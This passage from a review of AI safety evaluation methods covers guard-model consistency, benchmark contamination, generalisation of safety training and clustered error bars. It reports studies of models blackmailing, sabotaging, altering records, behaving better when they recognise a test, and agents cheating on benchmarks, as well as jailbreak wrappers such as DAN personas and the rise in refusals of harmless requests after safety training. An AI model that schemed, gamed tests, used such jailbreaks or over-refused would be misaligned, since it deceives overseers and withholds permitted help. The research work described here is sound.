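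Anonto and colleagues also report that refusals of risky-looking prompts are more coherent than refusals of low-risk ones. The published percentages correspond to 5 confused refusals out of 18 for the risky-looking prompts and 19 out of 32 for the low-risk ones. In another low-risk group, whose wording differed more from the originals, 3 of 11 refusals were confused, about the same rate as for the risky-looking prompts. These samples are too small to separate the effect of risk from that of wording.

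Their refusal labels are another source of error. The labels come from a search for phrases such as "sorry" and "cannot", so a helpful answer that contains one of these counts as a refusal. Hua and colleagues warn about this kind of rigid scoring. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 500 prompts, few enough for a person to check.

### Guard models that change their verdict

Researchers can test detectors in the same way. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded the answers that guard models score and kept the users' prompts unchanged. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe.

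They tested six guards, two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, on texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. Their *flip rate* is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label, so it tends to rise with the number of paraphrases. They then trained the guards to be more consistent, without using human labels. For each set of paraphrases, they computed a single target from the guard's own scores and adjusted the guard to bring every score closer to it. The table gives the average flip rates of the six guards.

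| Score of the original text | Before training | After training | Rescaled scores, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 52.1% | 7.8% | 31.9% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 55.6% | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| 0.75 or more (confidently safe) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Average of the three bands | 36.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

The average gives each band equal weight, however few texts it contains, so it does not mean that 36% of all texts changed label. The average can also change when the labels don't, as the last column shows. *Temperature scaling*, a standard way to correct overconfident scores, moves every score towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so no label changes and the number of flips stays the same. The average still falls by 15 points because texts move from one band to another.

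Dividing the texts at the threshold of 0.5 avoids this problem. Averaged over the six guards, the flip rate for texts first labelled unsafe fell from 68% to 45% after training. This improvement reduces the more dangerous error, in which a harmful answer passes once it is reworded. But for texts first labelled safe, the flip rate rose in five of the six guards, from 1.6% to 2.6% on average. If less than about 4% of the texts were first labelled unsafe, and training did not change that share much, the total number of flips would have risen.

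Some flips may also reflect changes in meaning. The same small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and decided which to keep. On a public set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. That share was probably higher for the paraphrases, since more of them would have been true matches before filtering. But one published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in, so a guard that scores the two differently is not necessarily wrong. Pinneri and Louizos also tested sets of refusals and agreements that people had written and checked. The guards' scores varied there too, so poor paraphrases cannot explain all of the sensitivity.

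Results with different training targets show why consistency has to be reported together with accuracy. Training on the plain average of the scores often gave the lowest flip rates, but the guards drifted towards labelling everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate labelled dataset fell by about 1%. The researchers preferred a more cautious target, which stays close to the lower scores when a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest. With that target, accuracy rose by about 2.5% on average.

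## When the model has been trained on items like those in the test

An outside evaluator can't hold test items out of a finished model's training data, so the model may already have been trained on a public test. Removing copies of the test from the training data solves only part of the problem, because a model can also learn from items that have the same content in different wording. Researchers call training on such items *soft contamination*.

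The most detailed evidence comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, the study of reasoning and programming tests that searched Olmo 3's published training data. It also measured how training on equivalents of test items changes scores.

### Equivalents in a published training set

The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A training text counted as a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. For each test problem and each of five training datasets, the researchers had a language model judge 100 texts from the closest 0.1% by embedding similarity. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first one flagged as duplicates.

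All the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces had at least one semantic duplicate.

This definition covers much more than rewording. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both, but a sceptic could say that a model trained on the duplicate has learned a standard method rather than seen the test in advance. When the researchers sorted the duplicates by type, 63% of those for CodeForces and 43% of those for MBPP were different problems with the same algorithm. Only 10% and 19%, respectively, were paraphrases in the same language.

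The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds, partly because the first judge missed many pairs in which the test problem is a special case of the training problem (30% for CodeForces and 17% for MBPP). But false alarms raise the figures. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs would find a false duplicate for 63% of the problems that have none. The recheck should remove many of these errors. They hardly matter for MBPP, since about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates. The 76% for CodeForces is less certain, because those problems had only a few duplicates each on average.

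Developers usually clean their training data by looking for strings shared with the test. The researchers ran several published procedures on the duplicates they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared strings of 50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared runs of 13 words) | 6.1% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.8% | 0.10% |
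| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tried, combined | 10.9% | 0.57% |

Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to detect. The filters might therefore catch a larger share of duplicates in raw data. But only the duplicates that survive filtering can still affect scores.

Filtering can also miss exact copies. The researchers found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed the error.

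### Training on half of a test

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each test in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then scored the model on the original items from both halves and on a related test. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries generated from logic trees, they made duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used in training.

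| Test and training items | Accuracy before | Half duplicated in training | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
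| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded tasks and new solutions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half of the items used in training and the half held out, so the model can't have been relying on its memory of particular mysteries. It had probably learned how to solve the kind of mystery that MuSR's program generates. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, did not change. The researchers call this pattern *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the gain reaches new items from the same test but not related tests.

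The pattern is clear only on MuSR. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases barely helped, and a version that combined three kinds of rewriting lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, the duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related programming test, by 12 points, which looks like broader learning.

The MuSR result shows why testing on a held-out half of the same benchmark can't establish broad generalisation. A developer could train on 125 mysteries, test on the other 125, and truthfully report a gain of 20 points on items the model had never seen. That gain would support the cluster claim for mysteries from this program, but it would be no evidence for the family claim, because the two halves share a template, a style and a kind of reasoning. Safety benchmarks built from one template or written by one team have the same weakness.

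The evidence that the gains don't carry over to other benchmarks is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, not logic puzzles. On MuSR, training on exact copies of test items raised accuracy by 16.5 points instead of 21 when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the worked solutions, so part of the gain comes from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

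### Duplicates at a natural rate

Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so the researchers estimated a natural rate from MBPP. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates, duplicates of each test problem make up about 0.4 × 0.001 of the training examples, or 4 in every 10,000. The researchers then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 mysteries in one half of the set. The table shows accuracy on the other half after ten passes through the data.

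| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points, at least as much as exact copies did, within the margin of error. The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. After five passes, there was no gap between the Olmo models trained with and without duplicates, while both Qwen models already showed one. About half of Olmo's later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

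The rate is "natural" only in a limited sense. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's post-training data or in the pretraining sample, so they used the rate for MBPP, whose simple programming exercises are common on the internet. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, MuSR material made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows what could happen to a test as widely duplicated as MBPP.

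These results are also weak evidence about safety scores, because the models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and the tests have right answers. Refusing is a single behaviour that applies to many requests, so it might carry over to new tasks more than skill at murder mysteries does. To find out, researchers have to train models for safety and test them on different tasks.

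### Safety training and unfamiliar situations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) published a direct comparison in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. They tried to make Claude Sonnet 4 behave better in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical. They averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three honeypots involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data could not have included the published scenario.

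| Added training data | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar honeypots, with safe responses | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, scaled up to 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like those in the honeypot test nearly eliminated the misbehaviour the test measures, but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out automated audits. They also trained on advice data, which they considered distant from the test because the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, whereas in a honeypot the model itself has to act. Training on the advice data did as well on the honeypots and better on an older version of the audits.

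The two datasets also differ in quality, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of distance from the test. A model rewrote every response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without this step, training on the advice data gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Training on honeypot data without the same rewriting gave a rate of 3%. Data close to the test may therefore still be the easiest way to improve the score on that test, and careful responses may explain much of the wider improvement.

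Released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in many other ways, but an outside evaluator who ran only the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 would have judged it too favourably. In follow-up work, Anthropic explored other simulated deployments and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, although results on the original blackmail tests had improved substantially.

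Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a broad test of this kind in September 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's model o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming in tests. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 held-out evaluations with more than 180 environments, which the researchers classed as outside the training distribution. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduces covert actions. An unfamiliar scenario may therefore differ less from training than it seems to if the model still recognises it as a test.

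### Training against one test or several

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) held out a whole benchmark for each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. AI agents designed training methods for small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, the agents saw their scores on three to five other benchmarks but not the test items, and the operating system blocked access to the held-out benchmark.

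For all ten problems, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If training had no effect on the hidden benchmarks, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. When they optimised several, a method had to work across different sources and framings. The visible jailbreak benchmarks, for example, used a meaningless suffix, a role-play persona and a rewording of the request.

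Each hidden benchmark measures the same problem as the visible ones, so this is evidence about new sources, not new kinds of misbehaviour. The agents may also have known some of the hidden benchmarks from their own training. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included building training data to imitate a visible benchmark. The trained models also did better in almost all of a separate set of multi-turn audits, which are a stronger test because they played no part in choosing the methods.

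*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for attacks. Training a model to resist one attack on AdvBench requests did little to help it resist other attacks. Training on a mixture of attacks raised its safety scores on three disguised versions of StrongREJECT from 0.20–0.25 to 0.87–0.99. The researchers describe the requests in the two datasets as disjoint. StrongREJECT does contain some AdvBench prompts, but too few to explain the gain. However, a mixture is more likely to include something close to any given test attack, so the larger gain does not necessarily mean that the training carried over to less similar attacks.

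### Fifteen attack families left out of training

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, held out attack families instead of benchmarks. They put each of 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless instructions into seven wrappers, including a research project, a novel, a hypothetical case and a role as "DAN", an AI that can "Do Anything Now". Because harmless requests came in the same wrappers, a model could not succeed by refusing every wrapped request. The models learned to restate the plain request before refusing or answering it.

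The researchers developed this into two methods. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training on the harmful examples and the harmless instructions without their wrappers. A-GCRT instead penalises inconsistency across wrapped versions of a request. For each version, it computes a score *s*, the model's preference for beginning with a refusal rather than an answer. It adds the variance of *s* across three versions to the training loss, along with a term that pushes the average of *s* up for harmful requests and down for harmless ones.

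The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The second and third rows are calculated from the published results for each family.

| Attacks | Before training | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 unseen families | 47.2% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| Five that impose an unrestricted persona | 62.7% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| The other ten | 39.5% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
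| GCG, optimised against each model | 47.1% | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| RandomSearch, optimised against each model | 49.6% | 12.7% | 21.3% |

Wu and colleagues call the 15 families unseen because none was used as a training wrapper. They do not measure how similar the attacks are to the wrappers, and some are clearly close. BetterDAN is related to the DAN wrapper, and four other families also tell the model to play an AI without rules. Leaving out these five changes the final rates little, so they don't explain the result. The study gives no success rate for the seven trained wrappers, so we can't tell how much protection is lost on unfamiliar attacks.

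The average also doesn't show where WIFA-Boost failed. It raised the success rate of attacks written in cipher from 10.0% to 17.5% on Qwen and from 1.5% to 9.0% on Llama. On Mistral, it lowered the success rate of ReNeLLM, an attack that nests the request inside another task, only from 30.5% to 28.0%.

A model can also resist unseen attacks by refusing more requests of every kind. After WIFA-Boost, Qwen refused 56.0% of the harmless but sensitive-looking requests in the OR-Bench benchmark, up from 25.7%. The rate also roughly doubled on the other two models. The A-GCRT result on Qwen is better evidence that a model learned to recognise intent, because successful attacks fell from 48.3% to 16.8% and OR-Bench refusals also fell, to 17.4%. On the other two models, A-GCRT raised refusals of harmless requests.

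The measured improvement also depends on the judge model. On harmful requests rewritten in five ways, A-GCRT raised Qwen's refusal rate by 24.6 points when measured with one judge model and by 11.2 points when measured with another.

### How far the test is from the training data

Most of these studies describe how the test items differ from the training items, such as by using a different attack, source or role for the model, but don't measure how large the difference is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures it by sorting the training and test prompts into harm categories. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. Training lowered the rate of harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% in these rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. Both are reductions of about three quarters, so the benefit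 hardly depended on how well the training data covered a category. However, the rare categories still appeared in training, and a stricter test would remove them entirely.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell test prompts from training prompts by their embeddings. Its AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three benchmarks, compared with 0.503 for telling apart two parts of the training data. These results rule out the possibility that the test sets are random samples of the training data, but they don't establish that the requests are new, because a classifier can succeed by recognising a dataset's style, as Fomin's did.

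A useful measure of distance should predict how much training changes the model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tests such a measure on harmful training. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations on the training prompts and used cosine similarity to measure how far each test prompt was from this average. In all twelve settings, the farther a prompt was from the average, the less likely it was to draw misbehaviour after fine-tuning.

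If the effect of safety training weakens with distance in the same way, a developer could use this measure to find the test prompts that its training is least likely to have affected. This is plausible, but good behaviour may not spread like bad behaviour. An outside evaluator would need the model's weights and its safety training data to calculate the measure.

### What an outside evaluator can do

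Private task families offer the most protection. The evaluator invents an attack method or a kind of scenario, does not publish it, and tests with it before anyone can train on it. Running the items through a developer's service may reveal them to the developer, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer will not keep or train on them. Once a family has leaked, or developers have used it to improve a model, evaluators can no longer use it to represent unseen families.

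Writing new test items after the model has finished training ensures that it hasn't seen those exact items, but their content may still be familiar. Scores on MuSR mysteries that were absent from the fine-tuning data still rose by 20 points. Scores on new prompts that follow an old benchmark's template would rise in the same way, so the evaluator has to change the template and the kind of request as well as the wording.

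It helps to keep both sorts of new item and compare scores on them with scores on the public items. The new items may be harder or easier, so the evaluator should also test a model that predates the benchmark's publication. The safety scores below are invented.

| Test items | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 70% | 97% | 27 points |
| New items in the same style | 69% | 96% | 27 points |
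| New private family | 64% | 76% | 12 points |

The newer model's advantage shrinks only in the third row, which is the pattern of shallow generalisation. If the model had merely memorised the public items, its advantage would shrink in the second row. The private family needs to leave room for improvement, or a flat score will be as uninformative as Olmo 3's on TrueDetective. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* similarly recommends reporting, next to each benchmark, a related test on which the model scores well above chance.

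Developers can supply information that no outside test can. The same study reviewed what the developers of nine models had disclosed about removing test items from training data. Every method they named relies on matching strings, except that the Gemini 2.5 report mentions filtering by meaning without explaining how.

For a safety score, a useful statement would list the attack methods, scenarios and public datasets used in safety training. It would also say how many equivalents were found for each test, how they were found, and whether the developer chose training data by looking at that test's results. Kutasov and colleagues provide part of this by stating that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios built like the honeypots. Readers therefore know to give little weight to those two models' scores on the blackmail test.

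Searching training data for equivalents of test items need not take much compute. Embedding 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data took about two days on eight H100 processors, and the data for post-training, the stage where most safety training takes place, comes to only about 4.4 gigabytes. A developer that won't publish its data could let an auditor run the search in confidence and publish the counts.

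## Error bars and predictions for task families not yet seen

Even a score from a clean, private test is an estimate, because other items would have given a different score. The usual error bar assumes that the items are independent, so it is too narrow when items come in groups. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*, and the same formulas work whether its members are rewordings of one request or different requests from one task family.

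### Standard errors for clustered items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger "super-population" of possible items. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on such a draw and the score on the whole population. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the draw picks whole clusters independently of each other, the squared standard error has two terms:

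SE² = *V*/*n* + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of items, *s*ᵢ is the score on item *i*, *s̄* is the average score and *V* is the variance of the scores. The first term is the usual formula for independent items. The sum in the second term runs over all ordered pairs of different items from the same cluster.

If a model passes 90% of the items, a pair of passes adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the sum, a pair of failures adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a pass paired with a failure subtracts 0.09. For independent items, these contributions cancel on average. When failures are concentrated in a few clusters, the pairs of failures outweigh the rest and the standard error grows.

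Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. It was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test with about three questions per passage.

### The design effect

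The size of the second term depends on how large the clusters are and on the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, works out the term for the case in which every pair of items in a cluster has the same covariance, τ². A cluster of *m* items has *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so *n*/*m* clusters of that size contribute *n*(*m* − 1)τ²/*n*². Since ρ is τ² divided by *V*, the formula becomes

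SE² = (*V*/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of items by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate.

Suppose a test has 20 clusters of ten items, and the clusters' pass rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1/9. This describes a model that handles most clusters almost perfectly and a few badly. A beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), here 0.90, and implies an intra-cluster correlation of 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), here 0.474. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.474 = 5.3, so the 200 items give about as much precision as 38 independent ones.

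The variance of a single pass-or-fail score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The first term of the formula is 0.09/200 = 0.00045 and the second is 0.00192, which gives a standard error of 0.049. Without the second term it would be 0.021. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to just under 100%, while the ordinary formula gives 86% to 94%.

More items per cluster would hardly help this evaluator. The table keeps the same pass rate and correlation and changes the design.

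| Clusters | Items per cluster | Total items | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 136 | 0.026 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 69 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 38 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 42 | 0.046 |

With 20 clusters, the effective sample size can't exceed 20/ρ, or about 42, however many items the evaluator writes. When clusters differ in size, *m* in the design effect becomes the cluster size averaged over items (the sum of the squared sizes divided by *n*), which gives large clusters more influence. For the 66 laboratory questions that Jin and colleagues sorted into 28 groups, that average is 5.3, compared with a simple average of 2.4 questions per group.

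The clusters in the formula have to match the claim. An error bar based on paraphrase clusters supports the cluster claim, since it reflects how the score would vary with other requests from the same families. For the family claim, each family has to count as one cluster, even if it contains hundreds of distinct requests. A test with three families then has three clusters, which is too few for any formula to produce a useful error bar. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of items, which would at least let readers see how few clusters there are.

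### Predicting one new cluster

A confidence interval of 80% to 100% describes the average over all clusters in the population, though people often misread it as a forecast for the next cluster. In the example, about 7% of clusters have a pass rate below 50%, and 5% have one below 37%. Testing 2,000 clusters instead of 20 would cut the standard error of the average to a tenth, but about 7% of clusters in the population would still have a pass rate below 50%.

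A developer worried about a new attack method usually needs the forecast for a single family. If an attacker could try ten new families from this population, there would be a 54% chance that the model passes less than half the time on at least one of them.

The evaluator can estimate the share of bad clusters by fitting a distribution, such as the beta, to the scores of the tested clusters. A normal distribution is risky here. The pass rates in the example have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so a normal forecast would run from 49% to 131%.

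There is also a rule that doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores. If a new cluster comes from the same population as 20 tested ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 21, so the chance that it scores below the worst tested cluster is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. With four tested families, the maximum is 1 in 5. The rule doesn't limit how far below the worst score the new cluster might fall.

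The test may contain no bad clusters. In the example, 21% of evaluations with 20 clusters would include none with a pass rate below 50%. An evaluator who looked only at the lowest-scoring cluster tested would then not see the problem.

### When no item fails

Safety tests often produce no failures. The scores then have zero variance, so the standard error, clustered or not, is also zero, which would imply complete certainty.

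A better method is to find how large the true failure rate could be before zero failures became surprising. If the rate is *p* and the *n* items are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1.5% for 200 items. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for pass-or-fail data.

If the 200 items form 20 clusters, the same calculation with *n* = 20 gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of clusters in which ten sampled items would include a failure. A cluster with a 5% failure rate would show no failures in ten independent items 60% of the time, so the bound does not limit the share of clusters with rare failures.

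The 14% is also a safe upper bound on the average failure rate over all items, whatever the correlation. A cluster with failure rate *p* passes ten independent items with probability (1 − *p*)^10, which is at most 1 − *p*. The actual bound depends on how strongly failures group together.

| How failures group | 95% upper bound on the average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Items fail independently | 1.5% |
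| Cluster rates follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.47 | 4.8% |
| Each cluster passes or fails as a whole | 14% |

If a test produces no failures, the evaluator can't tell which row applies, because the results contain no variation from which to estimate ρ. The evaluator has to take ρ from a similar test that did produce failures, or use the last row.

These bounds are valid only if the clusters were drawn independently and at random from the population the claim covers, the grader would have noticed a failure, and nobody fixed the system after an earlier run on the same clusters.

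The bounds are wide because published work tests few families. Even if we count AdvGuard's results on all four of its held-out attack families as clean passes, the 95% upper bound on the share of families that would defeat it is 53%. Getting that bound below 1% would require 299 families without a failure.

### Bootstraps, mixed models and few clusters

The *cluster bootstrap* estimates the standard error by simulation. The evaluator draws clusters at random from the tested ones, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and includes every item in each cluster drawn. The evaluator records the average score, repeats the draw several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This also works for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula, such as F1. An ordinary bootstrap draws single items, so it ignores clustering,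 as the ordinary standard error does.

A *mixed model* describes the structure directly. Mandujano Reyes's version adds up an overall mean, effects for the AI model, the cluster and the item, and random noise. It treats the cluster effects as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their variance, τ². A forecast for a new cluster requires this variance, which the clustered standard error and the bootstrap don't provide. For pass-or-fail scores, a logistic version is safer because it can't predict rates above 100%.

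Mixed models can fail without warning. Mandujano Reyes reports that a model fitted to weakly clustered pass-or-fail data estimated both variance components as zero, and so treated the items as independent. Comparing the model's standard error with the one from Miller's formula is a quick way to catch this.

With few clusters, both the clustered formula and the bootstrap give intervals that are too narrow. Both methods measure how far each cluster lies from the average of the tested clusters, which is always closer to those clusters than the population average is. The value 1.96 also assumes that the standard error is known exactly, but a few clusters give only a rough estimate of it. For *G* clusters of equal size, the standard correction multiplies the standard error by √(*G*/(*G* − 1)) and replaces 1.96 with the larger value from a *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom. This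 widens the interval by about 10% with 20 clusters, 58% with five and 170% with three.

The correction doesn't deal with skewed data. An evaluation that happens to include no cluster with a pass rate below 50% gets a score that is too high and an error bar that is too short. In the 21% of evaluations where this happens, the average score is 95% instead of 90%, and the clustered standard error is around 0.027 instead of 0.049. The lower end of the interval is then close to 90% and often above it.

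Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals contain the true value. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 items, drawing each cluster's pass rate from a beta distribution around the model's overall rate. In the smaller tests, ordinary, clustered and bootstrap intervals all contained the true value less often than they should. Even with 100 independent items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

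Only a Bayesian method had the right coverage at every size. It starts with many random guesses at the overall pass rate and how much the clusters vary. It weights each pair by how well it fits the number of passes in each cluster, then calculates the interval from the weighted guesses. Because the prior allows for failures, a test with no failures still gets an interval wider than zero.

The comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the same model and prior that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also generated data from other priors and found that Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual intervals. Under their settings, half of the simulated tests have an intra-cluster correlation above 0.59, which is plausible for paraphrases but perhaps high for broad task families. The evidence that the usual intervals fail in small tests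 is strong. With five families, though, the Bayesian answer will depend heavily on the prior, so the evaluator should report results for more than one prior.

### Repeated trials in ClawsBench

Evaluators of AI agents often run each task several times, and the runs of one task form a cluster. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 44 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, with five runs per task. In 24 of the tasks an agent could do harm, for example by forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails. In a pilot, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.48. With five runs per task, this correlation gives a design effect of 2.9, so each agent's 120 safety runs provide about as much information as 41 independent runs.

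Li and colleagues therefore averaged the runs of each task and resampled whole tasks 10,000 times. The table shows four of the agents, all run with the full set of added instructions on the same software framework. The last column shows the interval the ordinary formula would give for 120 independent runs.

| Agent | Unsafe runs | 95% interval, tasks resampled | 95% interval, runs treated as independent |
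|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 11% to 35% | 15% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 8% to 40% | 15% to 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 3% to 27% | 7% to 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 0% to 15% | 2% to 12% |

The first two agents have the same score but different intervals. The interval for Flash-Lite, the model used in the pilot, is about what a correlation of 0.48 predicts. The interval for Opus implies a correlation of nearly 0.9, which means Opus was unsafe on almost every run of some tasks and almost no runs of the others. A correlation measured on one model can therefore be wrong for another, and more runs of the same tasks would narrow the interval for Opus very little.

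With 24 tasks, even large differences are uncertain. GPT-5.4 had less than a third as many unsafe runs as Opus, but no difference between any two agents remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Without the added instructions, five of the six agents had no unsafe runs. The bootstrap gave each of them an interval of 0% to 0%, because resampling tasks that all scored zero can only produce zero. The zero-failure bound for 24 tasks is 12%. These agents also completed at most 1% of the safety runs successfully, so their lack of unsafe runs mostly reflects how little they did.

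The intervals cover new tasks only of the kinds already in the benchmark. Intervals for new kinds of task would have to treat each family, such as the email tasks or the Slack tasks, as a single observation, and the benchmark has only six families. The researchers also point out that they wrote the added instructions after studying failures on largely the same tasks, so the improvement from those instructions may be smaller elsewhere. The intervals don't account for this effect.

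### Families in METR's time-horizon data

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. A system's *time horizon* is how long humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures capability, but it influences decisions about safety. METR's public data has 228 tasks in 79 families, and two reanalyses from 2026 use the family as the unit of analysis.

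*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares three ways to weight the tasks. One family might have 16 tasks and another only one.

| Weight of each task | Total weight of the two families | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16 to 1 | A random task from the suite |
| 1/√(family size) | 4 to 1 | A compromise, which METR uses |
| 1/(family size) | 1 to 1 | A random family |

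The last row best fits a claim about new families, but it gives a family with one task as much influence as a family with many, which makes the estimate noisier. The compromise reduces the noise but does not correspond to any population.

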